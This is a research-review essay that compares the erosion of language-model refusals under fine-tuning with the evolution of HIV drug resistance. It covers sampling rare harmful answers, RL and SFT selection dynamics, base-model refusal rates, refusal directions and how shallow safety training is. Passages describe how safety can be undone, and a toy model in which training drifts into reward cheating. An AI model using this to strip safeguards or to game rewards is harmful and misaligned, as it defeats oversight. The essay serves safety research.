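In both models, the examples that weakened refusals most also made the output more like the base model's. Reversion predicts this, but part of the effect may have a simpler explanation. These examples were mainly tasks with short answers, which clashed with the models' wordy style. A model that learns to be terse may resemble its base model in style, whatever happens to its refusals. Bach and colleagues also checked whether these examples pushed the weights back towards the base model. They found correlations of only 0.18 to 0.41, limited to parts of the final layer, and no effect in the middle layers.

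Even if the model moves back towards its earlier behaviour, the cause is probably different from the cause of reversion in HIV. The original virus returns because it outcompetes the resistant one, but harmless fine-tuning data contains few or no harmful requests, so refusing and complying don't compete during training. The loss of refusals may be more like the decay of a trait that natural selection no longer maintains, as when cave animals lose their sight. However, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally recovered as ordinary training continued, which is hard to explain if ending safety training is enough to make refusals fade.

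### What repeated sampling can show

If harmful compliance exists as a rare answer before fine-tuning, repeated sampling should eventually find it. Let p be its prevalence for a particular request. The chance that n independent samples are all free of harmful answers is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the probability p of a harmful answer is 0.001, a test of 1,000 samples has a 63% chance of finding at least one. Such tests would find one harmful answer on average, but more than a third of them would find none.

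Differences between requests make rare answers harder to find. Suppose half the requests have a p of 0 and the other half a p of 0.002. The average is still 0.001, but with 1,000 samples per request, the chance of finding a harmful answer is 0% for the first half and 86% for the second, or 43% on average. Taking more samples per request could not raise that average above 50%. Variation between HIV patients lowers the average risk of resistance for the same reason.

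A test that finds no harmful answers can only put an upper limit on p. If n samples contain none, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), by the AI research company Goodfire, reports a test with unusually many samples. A small model, OLMo 2 1B, received a mild request for something hurtful to say about a birthday party. It refused in all 50,000 samples before a round of reinforcement learning and complied in about one in 100 afterwards. By the 3/n rule, the prevalence of compliance had been below six in 100,000, so it rose at least 160-fold.

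Goodfire's sampling method could have hidden the behaviour, so the samples don't show that training created it. At each step the program kept only the most likely tokens, enough to make up 95% of the probability. If a refusal began with a token that had a 96% chance, the program would have discarded every alternative, even if the remaining 4% all led to compliance. Goodfire would then never have seen those answers, however many samples it drew. The limit of six in 100,000 therefore applies only to the model as Goodfire sampled it, and the model's full distribution may have contained far more compliance.

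Goodfire also showed that training can change a model before the change appears in ordinary samples. After 5% of the reinforcement learning, another 50,000 samples still contained only refusals. When Goodfire exaggerated the difference between the model's probabilities before and after that training, the model complied in about one sample in 25.

The sampling formula has the same form as the one for resistance from standing variation, 1 − (1 − P)^B, but its symbols mean different things. In HIV, p corresponds to the frequency of resistant virus, and n to the number of virus genomes that a laboratory reads. Pennings's average frequency before treatment also happens to be 0.001, so a laboratory that read 1,000 genomes from a patient with that frequency would have a 63% chance of finding resistance. Each resistant copy in the effective population would still have only a 3.4% chance of establishing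 itself during three-drug therapy, so finding resistance would not mean that the resistant virus was going to take over.

B is the number of copies that each get a chance to spread, whereas n is the size of the test. Doubling n makes a rare answer easier to find but doesn't change the model. We also can't infer P from p, because whether a harmful answer becomes more common depends on what training does with it. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* makes a similar distinction for models that learn from samples. A behaviour with a frequency of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 training examples, but a single copy can still be lost when the next model learns from them.

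## Rewarding samples compared with supplying examples

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning can both make a rare harmful answer common. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce such an answer before it can be rewarded, but the examples used in supervised fine-tuning can contain answers the model has never given. This difference determines whether training counts as selection in the strict sense.

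### The push on an answer the model samples

The simplest model of training has one prompt and a fixed list of possible answers. Each answer i has an adjustable score ℓᵢ, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

πᵢ = e^(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(ℓⱼ).

Raising one score makes that answer more likely and all the others less likely. If answer i earns a reward of rᵢ, the average reward is R = Σ πᵢ·rᵢ, and reinforcement learning moves each score in proportion to its effect on R. Raising ℓᵢ increases πᵢ at the rate πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) and reduces every other πⱼ at the rate πᵢ·πⱼ, which gives

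∂R/∂ℓᵢ = πᵢ·rᵢ − πᵢ·Σⱼ πⱼ·rⱼ = πᵢ·(rᵢ − R).

The term in brackets is the answer's advantage, which is its reward compared with the model's average reward. The push on an answer is its prevalence times its advantage. This is selection in the strict sense, because the change depends only on how common each answer already is and how much reward it gets.

Real training estimates this push from samples. Soubki and colleagues write out the update for GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer with the others sampled for the same prompt. Sampled answer k gets an advantage Aₖ, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the spread of rewards in the group. With a learning rate of η and G answers in the group, the score of a possible answer c changes by

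(η/G) · Σₖ Aₖ·(1ₖ − π_c),

where 1ₖ is 1 if sample k was answer c and 0 otherwise. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the π_c term cancels, leaving only the advantages of the samples that were answer c. If none of them was, the score of c stays exactly where it was. Its probability can still shift as the other scores change, but it gets no push of its own.

### The push on an answer somebody supplies

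Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, set the goals of the two methods side by side. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward of the model's own answers, while supervised fine-tuning maximises the log-probability of the supplied ones. In the softmax model, the push on the score of a supplied answer i is

∂ log πᵢ/∂ℓᵢ = 1 − πᵢ.

This push is close to its maximum of 1 whether the answer's probability is one in a thousand or one in a trillion, and it shrinks as the model learns. In a real language model the same formula applies to each token, so the push is strongest on the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

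More generally, if answer i makes up a share qᵢ of the training answers, the average push on its score is

qᵢ − πᵢ.

Training only on harmful answers sets q to 1 for harmful compliance, so the average push is the 1 − π above. Training on a fair sample of the model's own answers makes q equal to π, so the average push is zero. A developer can also sample the model's answers, keep only the good ones and fine-tune on those. If w is the chance of keeping a particular answer and w̄ is the average chance, then q is π·w/w̄ and the push is π·(w/w̄ − 1), which is again prevalence times an advantage. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore also be selection, as long as the model wrote the answers.

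When the training answers come from outside the model, the data introduce the variant. The closest parallel in HIV is infection with resistant virus from another person, which Pennings's model leaves out. A patient infected this way can have a resistant viral population without having carried any resistant virus before.

### How rarity affects speed

Now suppose the model has only two behaviours, complying with prevalence π and refusing. Under natural selection with constant fitness, the log-odds of one type against another, L = ln(π/(1 − π)), rise by the same amount every generation. In reinforcement learning, complying gets a push of π(1 − π)·d, where d is its reward minus the reward for refusing, and refusing gets an equal push in the opposite direction. The log-odds therefore rise at the rate

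dL/dt = 2d·π(1 − π).

With supplied harmful answers, the rate is 2(1 − π).

Integrating these rates gives the time a behaviour takes to reach 50% prevalence. The table shows this time relative to the time needed from a starting prevalence of 1%, so you can compare figures within a column but not between columns.

| Starting prevalence | Natural selection | Reinforcement learning | Supplied examples |
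|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1.5 | 9.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.01% | 2.0 | 93 | 1.8 |

Under reinforcement learning, a behaviour that starts in 0.1% of a model's answers takes about nine times as long to become common as one that starts in 1%, because a rare answer seldom appears in a batch of samples and training cannot favour it until it does. Under natural selection, the same difference in starting frequency makes a virus variant take only one and a half times as long, because a variant grows by the same percentage in each generation whether it is rare or common.

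Supervised fine-tuning on supplied answers is not strictly selection, but its timing is much closer to natural selection's than the timing of training that rewards samples, because it shows the model the rare answer at every step. A fast rise from a very low starting prevalence therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning selected the behaviour, since supplied examples would make almost any behaviour rise quickly.

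### Forecasts for the Beam model

The AI company Reflection applied the reinforcement learning equation to a large model of its own. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company first fine-tuned Beam on example answers and then used reinforcement learning on a very large scale. Other companies had reported that most safety-relevant behaviours are already in place before that second stage. Reflection agreed that the starting point was informative, but found that the prevalence of a behaviour could still change dramatically. Borrowing from population genetics, it forecast the change with

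dL/dt ≈ 2κη·g·π(1 − π).

Here g is the behaviour's selective advantage, measured in standard deviations of reward within a group of answers, and κη is a constant for how fast the model learns under the training recipe. A behaviour becomes more common if g is positive, becomes rarer if g is negative, and stays at its starting prevalence if g is near zero. Reflection measured π and g from a few dozen scored groups before reinforcement learning, and fitted κη to one completed run.

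The ninefold delay in the table assumes that g stays fixed. If the behaviour alone decided the reward, rewards would vary less when the behaviour was rarer, which would make g larger. With very large groups of answers, the delay would then fall to about threefold. But with groups of eight or 16, most groups contain no example of a rare behaviour and give it no push, so the total push remains roughly proportional to prevalence.

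The largest test concerned reward rather than particular behaviours. Applying the same update to the average reward R gives dR/dt = κη·σ, where σ is the standard deviation of reward within groups. If all the answers to a prompt score the same, σ is zero and the equation predicts no gain from that prompt. Across 318 training runs, the correlation between predicted and actual gains in reward was 0.79, so the equation accounted for about 62% of the variation in gains. A simpler forecast, the pass@k ceiling, had a correlation of 0.46 and accounted for about 21%. This ceiling is the share of prompts for which at least one of k sampled answers succeeds, so it depends on whether good answers exist but not on how quickly training can make them more common.

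The forecasts for behaviours were coarser. With the same constant, the equation predicted whether a misbehaviour would spread or shrink under different reward functions. Reflection used such forecasts to design filters and rewards against habits such as needless formatting, which are common enough to measure in a few dozen groups. If a behaviour appears once in a thousand answers, 30 groups of 16 answers would contain no example 62% of the time, and the forecast would have no starting value.

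Reflection also had to deal with a behaviour that was too rare to reward. Beam at first rarely declined factual questions it couldn't answer, so the company fine-tuned it on answers from an earlier version of Beam that had already been trained to abstain. About two thirds of these answers were abstentions and the rest were correct answers. Reflection then began reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer.

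Under those rewards, a model with a chance p of being right gains 0.5 − p on average by abstaining, so abstention has a selective advantage only on questions the model is more likely to get wrong than right. Before this training, when Beam reasoned for longer about test questions on which it had abstained with little reasoning, it answered 41% of them wrongly. After the training, it answered 12% wrongly. Supplied examples had made abstention common enough to reward, and selection then determined which questions Beam abstained on. An observer who saw only the second stage would be right to call it selection but could still be wrong about where the behaviour came from.

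### When a rare behaviour takes off

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how rare a behaviour can be before reinforcement learning fails to reinforce it. They trained small models from scratch on 9 million puzzle games, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. In a typical game, a key usually opens a chest, but if the key has failed twice, another tool, such as a hammer, is more likely to work. They varied how often the training games showed this switch after two failures, from one decision in 23 to one in 23,000, and then rewarded the models for winning.

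When the switch appeared in one in 23 of the decisions in the games, nine out of ten runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in one in 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. Reinforcement learning instead reduced the switch's already small probability by between a quarter and a half, because the key usually worked and kept earning rewards.

The expected number of successful groups, meaning groups in which at least one attempt switched and won, was a better predictor of which runs learned the switch than the number of attempts that found it. The number of attempts did not explain the difference between runs. If each attempt has probability q of switching and winning, a group of N attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. Across 400 runs, the chance of learning the switch was 10% with about 10 expected successful groups, 50% with 35 and 90% with 80.

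This count explains why larger groups did worse with the same total number of attempts. Switching was rewarded, and so could be learned, only in the roughly 5% of problems where the chest had changed. With groups of 256, 102,400 attempts make 400 groups, of which about 20 had a changed chest, and one run in ten learned to switch. With groups of four, about 1,280 groups had a changed chest, and nine runs in ten learned to switch.

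The comparison with HIV fails here. In Pennings's model, each resistant particle has its own independent chance of establishing itself. If each successful group likewise had an independent chance of starting the change, dividing the training budget among several fresh starts would make no difference, but it lowered the success rate. With one, two, four and eight starts on the same total budget, at least one run learned the switch in 9, 7, 5 and 3 out of 10 training attempts, respectively. Each success evidently makes the next more likely, and a restart loses that progress.

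In principle, the models could learn the switch however rare it was, given a large enough budget. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues later gave the models that had seen the switch in one decision in 232 four or eight times the original budget, and 15 of 20 runs learned it, almost exactly as the count predicted. For a switch ten times rarer, the count implies that about 40 times the original budget would give even odds of learning it. The threshold of 35 groups is specific to this puzzle and training recipe, and nobody has measured the equivalent number for harmful compliance.

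### Early chance and lock-in

Near the threshold, luck seemed to decide which runs learned the switch. Geodesic uses a small mathematical model to show how early luck can have lasting effects. The model chooses among three actions, two of which earn the same high reward while the third earns less. Because the two good actions have the same advantage, A, the ratio between their probabilities changes at the rate

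d/dt ln(π₁/π₂) = A·(π₁ − π₂).

If the first action starts more common, the right-hand side stays positive, so the first action keeps gaining on the second and eventually dominates even though it is no better. The gains slow as the third action disappears, because the average reward approaches the reward of the two good actions and A shrinks towards zero. Natural selection does not have this effect, because two equally fit variants keep the same ratio on average. Chance can change the ratio, but a variant that has just become more common by luck is no more likely to gain again in the next generation.

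When Geodesic trained the model on samples instead of exact averages, runs that started with the two good actions equally common ended with very different proportions of each. Whichever action came up more often in the first few samples was reinforced more, which made it more likely to come up again. Larger batches and smaller learning rates reduced this variation between runs.

A common strategy eventually loses its advantage if a rarer one earns more reward. In another version, an honest strategy solves 80% of tasks and a cheating strategy always gets the full reward. A model that starts out rarely cheating becomes honest, but it switches to cheating if training continues for long enough. The initial rate of cheating then determines only how long the honest behaviour lasts. Geodesic presents all of this as a source of intuition and doesn't claim that real language models behave the same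 way.

Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, gives an extreme example from a small language model. Zhong had Qwen3.5-2B rate its own answers from 0 to 9 and used the ratings as rewards. The 60 training runs started from the same weights and used the same prompts in the same order. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5. Afterwards, its stated identity differed between runs, and included Llama-3 and the "Guardian Angel of China". One run produced the persona of a party loyalist, and another produced incoherent strings of hyphenated words.

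Sampling luck is probably not the only cause, because the ratings changed along with the model and half the runs used a differently worded prompt to get them. Zhong calls the work a toy project, but it shows that identical models can diverge widely during training. A wide spread between runs is therefore weaker evidence here than in Luria and Delbrück's fluctuation test.

### Whether reinforcement learning only amplifies

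Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can do more than amplify what a model already does. Much of the evidence that it only amplifies comes from sampling models repeatedly. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning improves a model's first answer but rarely enables it to solve problems that the base model couldn't solve in many attempts. They also cite work in which models trained from scratch on known data converged on one of the output formats in that data.

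Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested the idea by controlling which strategies a model had learned. They gave Qwen2.5 1.5B arithmetic problems with scrambled symbols, so that it couldn't simply rely on the maths it already knew. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to work forwards from the start of a problem, backwards from the end, or either way at random. Working forwards suits problems that ask for a result, and working backwards suits those that ask for an unknown starting number.

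After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the models that had learned only one strategy levelled off at about 60% correct (forwards) or 50% (backwards). Those that had learned both reached at least 95%. Most of the improvement came from learning which strategy suited which problem. Reinforcement learning also made the models better at carrying out a strategy, but only when the new problems were harder than the earlier ones. No new strategy appeared. These results are fairly good evidence for selection in this task, though a third strategy was unlikely to appear in a task with two obvious ways to solve it.

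The best evidence on the other side comes from the puzzle experiment, which had nine rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool. Most runs learned to switch tools for all nine rules or for none. In one run, the model never tried switching tools for one of the rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of doing so rose by 93 percentage points. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues explain that the training reinforced a general skill, trying the other tool after the usual one fails, and that success on some rules carried over to the rest. This selected the general skill, but the switch for that one rule looks much more like something training created.

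Repeated selection can also produce behaviour that no test would have found at the start. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, independently. It then produces the whole solution once in 10 billion attempts, too rarely for any sampling test to detect. If training on easier problems rewards the steps separately until the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it produces the whole solution in 35% of attempts. Each stage of training only made an existing behaviour more common, but the result is practically new. In the same way, a virus can acquire resistance that requires several mutations if each mutation helps on its own.

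The argument over amplification is therefore partly about which unit to count and how many samples to draw. It also mostly concerns tasks unlike refusal, because these experiments measured puzzles, arithmetic and output formats, where the difficulty lies in finding a good answer. A safety-trained model that has the relevant knowledge doesn't need to discover a difficult strategy to comply with a harmful request, so the limits that researchers find for reasoning may not apply to lost refusals.

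### Changes that nobody rewarded

Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals even though nothing in the data rewards harmful compliance. Soubki and colleagues propose that in reinforcement learning this could happen through "trait hitchhiking", where a trait that tends to accompany well-rewarded answers spreads along with them. Similarly, harmless mutations near a resistance mutation in HIV spread with it.

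They tested this on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, using arithmetic questions with four answer options. Each prompt mentioned that someone had suggested a particular answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. This effect stayed near zero when the training suggestions were absent, or were right 10% or 25% of the time (random suggestions would be right 25% of the time).

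The Price equation tracked the change closely, ending within 0.033 of the direct measurement in every condition. Copying a suggestion that is usually right is itself a good way to earn the reward, so following suggestions looks more like a learned shortcut than a harmless mutation carried along by a useful one.

A second experiment is closer to true hitchhiking. Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 features, or patterns in a model's internal activations, while they trained it on school maths problems. Generally, features that were more active in correct answers at the start became more common, and those more active in wrong answers became rarer. The changes predicted by their equation had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes. But the equation needs each answer's probability both before and after a training step, so it accounts for changes once they have happened. Soubki and colleagues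 say that forecasting would require further assumptions, and Reflection's equation supplies one possible set.

Varied training may favour traits that are useful across many tasks. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, models how skills specific to one task compete with a general habit of reasoning about what the grader will reward. Practice on any task strengthens the general habit on every task, so adding tasks can make it outcompete the specific skills even if it starts out very rare. This happens only if the habit improves performance on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do, and the post warns against taking the model's details too seriously. A general readiness to answer might benefit in the same way and carry over to harmful requests, but that is speculation. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from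 OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a formal way to measure the training pressures that make traits more common.

In supervised fine-tuning, the effect on other behaviours follows from the shared weights. Training on answer a to prompt x changes the weights by η·∇log π(a | x), where ∇ is the direction in the weights that raises the quantity fastest. To a first approximation, the log-odds L of complying with some harmful request then change by

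ΔL ≈ η · ∇log π(a | x) · ∇L.

The second dot is the dot product of the two directions, which is positive if they point partly the same way, negative if they point partly opposite ways and zero if they are perpendicular. For different prompts, it is always zero in the softmax model with separate scores for every prompt, but usually not in a language model.

How often the model complies doesn't appear in this expression, although it could affect ∇L indirectly. If ordinary fine-tuning works this way, a model that complies once in a million samples could lose its refusals almost as readily as one that complies once in a thousand, and the change would not be selection in the strict sense. That fits Guo and colleagues' finding that models with extra refusal training, which gave no harmful answers at first, often lost as much refusal as the released versions. But the approximation is incomplete.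 In the same study, even the ordinary examples least similar to harmful training in their effect on the weights badly weakened refusals.

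## Whether refusal and compliance are both present before fine-tuning

The comparison with HIV treats harmful compliance as a rare variant, like the one virus particle in a thousand that already resists a drug. At best, that describes a model after safety training. Base models often comply with harmful requests but also refuse surprisingly often, so both behaviours exist before safety training. For selection to explain why fine-tuning later removes refusals, compliance must also have survived safety training at a low frequency, which is harder to establish.

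### How often base models refuse

In *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to each of three base models: Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and the safety-trained versions of the same models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't refusing at random. The finding contradicted the common view that base models do not refuse harmful requests, which *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) had repeated three months earlier.

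Later studies agree that base models sometimes refuse, but the rates they report differ. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 21% of 100 harmful requests, while the safety-trained version refused 98%. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a different set of requests and found that the Llama 3 8B base model refused 55% and the Qwen2.5 7B base model refused 61%.

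A base model that doesn't refuse may just ramble or repeat the question, so Yu and colleagues also used Llama Guard to classify the answers. It classified 48% of Llama's answers and 33% of Qwen's as harmful. Llama's refusal rate and harmful-answer rate add up to 104%, so at least 4% of its answers must have been counted as both, perhaps because they opened with a refusal and then complied.

The next table shows how often the same two base models gave harmful answers in a separate run on three standard sets of requests. The XSTest requests are harmful but worded to resemble harmless ones.

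| Base model | HarmBench | AdvBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 50% | 53% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34% | 7.5% | 62% |

Qwen's rate is eight times as high on one set of prompts as on another, so no single number describes how compliant a base model is. Rates also vary widely across other base models and tests. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that an ordinary base model gave harmful completions to 44% of prompts, while *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports 9.9% for another base model.

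Even the lowest of these figures, 7.5%, is 75 times Pennings's average frequency of resistant virus before treatment. Harmful compliance in a base model looks more like one of two common types than a rare mutant, and it becomes rare only after safety training.

### Where a base model's refusals come from

People refuse requests in ordinary writing, so a model trained to predict text could learn refusal from it. But recent base models have also learned from other text. Web text gathered since late 2022 contains ChatGPT's answers, including refusals, and developers choose what goes into the training data. Readers of Kissane and colleagues' post pointed out that Google had filtered "unwanted or unsafe utterances" from Gemma 2's training data, and that Alibaba had trained Qwen2 partly on text from earlier Qwen models and on examples of instructions with answers. Alibaba may have done the same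 for Qwen 1.5.

Refusals copied into the pretraining data make a base model more likely to refuse, and filtering that data makes it less likely to give harmful answers. A model trained this way has already had a mild form of safety training, even though its developer calls it a base model. The effect can be large. In *Safety Pretraining*, building safety into the first stage of training cut a base model's rate of harmful completions from 44% of prompts to 11%.

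LLaMA 1 is a cleaner case because Meta collected the model's web text before ChatGPT's release. It still refused about half the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while those of its safety-trained version were long and moralising. When Kissane and colleagues pushed the base model to refuse more, it often responded that it did not understand the request or could not answer it, which they call an "incompetent refusal".

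Pythia 12B, a base model with publicly documented training data, refused 13% of harmful requests, according to a comment under the post. Another commenter looked for a source of such refusals in the data but found none. When the prompt began by describing a conversation with a helpful and polite AI assistant, Pythia refused 100% of the requests, though many of the refusals were incompetent. A sentence or two of context had raised the refusal rate without changing the weights. How often a base model refuses therefore depends on the text before its answer, whereas a virus population has one composition at a given moment. One commenter suggested that a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant".

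Some refusals may occur because the model can't do what was asked. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes a model that refused every harmful request in Hausa before the study's own safety training. A judge model rated 96% of those refusals as low quality, and the model was also unhelpful on 74% of harmless requests. It wrote Hausa too poorly to help with either kind of request. Inability probably doesn't explain most of the refusals that Kissane and colleagues counted, because their base models refused so few harmless requests, but it could explain a good part of Pythia's 100% refusal rate.

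### One answer per request

Kissane and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token, so each model gave one fixed answer to each request, and their 48% is a share of requests. It could come from a model that always refused about half of the requests and always complied with the rest, or from one that was almost equally likely to refuse or comply on every request. Refusal and compliance are competing answers to the same request only in the second case.

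A simple calculation shows how much this leaves open. Let L be the log-odds that a model refuses a request, and suppose that L varies between requests along a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of s. Suppose also that the fixed answer is a refusal whenever L is above zero. A refusal rate of 48% then puts the centre of the curve at −0.05s, and a rate of 90% puts it at 1.28s. Safety training has moved the curve by 1.33s, but the refusal rates don't reveal how large s is. For a request at the centre of the curve, the chance that the safety-trained model complies is

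1/(1 + e^(1.28s)).

| Spread between requests, s | Chance of compliance after safety training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22% |
| 5 | 1 in 600 |
| 10 | 1 in 370,000 |

All three rows fit the measured 48% and 90% equally well. In the first, anyone who sampled a few answers would see the safety-trained model comply. In the last, compliance with a typical request would be so rare that hardly any test could find it, even though the base model complied with about half of all requests. Researchers could estimate s by sampling many answers to each request from both versions of a model. Until they do, we can infer little from the high rate of compliance in base models about how much of it remains after safety training.

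### Whether safety training builds on existing refusals

If base models already refuse, safety training might simply make refusal more common. To look for signs of this inside the models, Kissane and colleagues extracted a "refusal direction" from a model's activations for harmful and harmless requests, using the same kind of subtraction that Moskvoretskii and colleagues used for "evil". Adding this direction to the base models' activations made them refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, whether the direction came from the base model or its safety-trained version. For Qwen and Gemma, further tests indicated that both versions relied on the same direction, so Kissane and colleagues concluded that safety training had reinforced a mechanism that was already there.

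LLaMA 1 did not fit this pattern. The directions transferred less well between its two versions, and the base model's refusals did not seem to depend on a single direction. Safety training may have created much of LLaMA 1's refusal mechanism from scratch. Kissane and colleagues caution that the model was also weaker and sometimes just repeated the request, so the absence of ChatGPT's answers from its training data may not explain the difference.

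Newer evidence casts doubt on the idea that fine-tuning simply reuses the base model's refusal mechanism, even in recent models. Du and colleagues extracted refusal directions from the base and safety-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the two pointed very different ways. Adding the safety-trained model's own direction to its activations made it refuse 100% of harmless requests, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. Directions for truthfulness, which separate true statements from false ones, worked almost equally well in either version. The method can therefore detect a mechanism that survives training, but it did not find one for refusal.

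These results are compatible if recognising harm and refusing are separate steps. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reports that harmful requests push a base model's activations towards the safety-trained model's refusal direction, while harmless ones do not. A base model therefore already distinguishes the two kinds of request, and safety training can build a new connection from that distinction to the words of a refusal.

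Yu and colleagues searched for the neurons responsible for refusal. Without changing the weights, their program adjusted which neurons were switched on until a small set could reproduce example refusals and the remaining neurons reproduced example harmful answers. In Llama 3 8B, the small set contained less than 1% of the neurons searched. With the other searched neurons switched off, the base model refused every harmful request in a new test, compared with only 48% for the whole base model.

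They take this as evidence that base models contain weak refusal circuits. But the program selected neurons that made the model refuse, so it may have produced refusal by combining neurons that did not work together before. A set that made the model refuse every request, including harmless ones, would also have scored 100%. Independent searches of the same model found sets that overlapped by only 26% on average, so there is no single refusal circuit to treat as the equivalent of a pre-existing HIV variant.

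A training experiment gives better evidence of whether existing parts matter. Yu and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B safety training that could change only the neurons they had identified, or only the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Harmful answers fell from about 50% to 5% with the identified neurons and to 20% with random ones, averaged over four runs. For Qwen2.5 7B, they fell from 34% to 11% with the identified neurons and to 20% with random ones. Safety training evidently works better when it can change the identified neurons, but it can also produce a good deal of refusal by changing random ones.

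The useful side of an assistant's behaviour seems to be more fully present in base models. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) gave base models a few example answers and rough hints about content, without changing their weights. The base models' answers were as similar to those of trained assistants as the assistants' answers were to one another. Such answers count as latent variants. However, the hints supplied part of the content, and the experiment examined what later training adds to a base model, not how much of its harmful behaviour remains after safety training.

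### What safety training leaves in place

Evidence that harmful behaviour survives safety training can mean three things. The behaviour may still be present, either as an occasional answer or as a working mechanism that the model seldom uses. It may be absent, but a small change to the weights would produce it. Or it may be absent, but more training can bring it back. Fine-tuning can select a behaviour only if the model already has it, but many studies cited as evidence of selection establish only one of the two weaker claims.

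One of the clearest demonstrations that a mechanism can survive fine-tuning comes from GPT-2 medium, a small model OpenAI released in 2019. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) first located weights in the model that made insults and obscenities more likely. They then trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. After about 6,000 pairs, the average toxicity score of the model's answers to especially provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

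Training hardly changed the weights in GPT-2 that promoted toxic words. Across the whole model, the weights before and after training had cosine similarities above 0.99. Many tiny changes in earlier layers shifted the model's activations so that they triggered the toxic weights less often. Lee, Bai and colleagues conclude that training bypassed the toxic behaviour without removing it, and a small internal change raised the toxicity score from 0.208 back to 0.458. The mechanism was therefore still present after training, and so was the behaviour, since 0.208 is well above zero. But GPT-2 was completing toxic sentences, not answering or refusing requests, so the result is evidence only by analogy that fine-tuning selects harmful compliance.

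Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, examined refusal more directly, using an artificial language in which they defined what was unsafe. Each instruction paired an operation with an object, as "design" can be paired with "bicycle" or "bomb". Neither part was unsafe by itself. They trained a small model to follow all the instructions, then used three methods to teach it to answer unsafe ones with a "null" symbol, which stood for a refusal.

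They then looked at the change that safety training had made to the weights in particular layers,

ΔW = W_after − W_before.

ΔW had a large effect on how the model processed unsafe instructions and almost none on how it processed safe ones. Its outputs were nearly perpendicular to those of the old weights, so it added something the old weights could not produce. Strengthening ΔW beyond what training had done made the weakest of the three methods more effective without harming answers to safe instructions. Jain, Lubana and colleagues found similar patterns when they compared the base and safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

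The study is good evidence that a safety-trained model remains close to one that complies. Safety training made a small, specialised change and left most of the existing mechanisms as they were, so a later change of similar size could plausibly undo it. The study does not show that the trained model still sometimes complied. It also suggests that safety training can create refusal, since nothing in the small model's earlier training would have led it to answer unsafe instructions with the null symbol. The Llama results are less clear on this point, because the difference between a base model and its safety-trained version also includes everything the model learned about conversation.

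Refusal may be easy to reverse for another reason, which Qi and colleagues, who ran the 2023 fine-tuning experiments, proposed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. To see why this matters, let h be the chance that an answer opens by complying, and c the chance that it then becomes harmful. If answers that open with a refusal never turn harmful, the prevalence of harmful answers is

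h · c.

Suppose a base model starts to comply with harmful requests with probability h = 0.5 and, once it has started, goes on to give the harmful answer with probability c = 0.9. It then gives harmful answers 45% of the time. If safety training cuts h to 0.001 and leaves c unchanged, the rate drops to 0.09%. Later training then has to restore only the opening, because the model is still as likely to continue once it has started to comply. This again shows that compliance is near. Whether the model still complies occasionally depends on h, which a change concentrated on the opening can make extremely small.

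Other studies mainly show that behaviour can return. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying capabilities. The model usually learned a minimal "wrapper" on top of them, and when later training made a hidden capability useful again, it came back after only a few updates. They warn that someone could accidentally remove a model's safety wrapper by fine-tuning the model on an unrelated task. The quick return suggests that the capability had survived, but models can learn some new behaviours just as quickly. Even if the capability did survive, it is closer to knowledge than to a disposition to comply.

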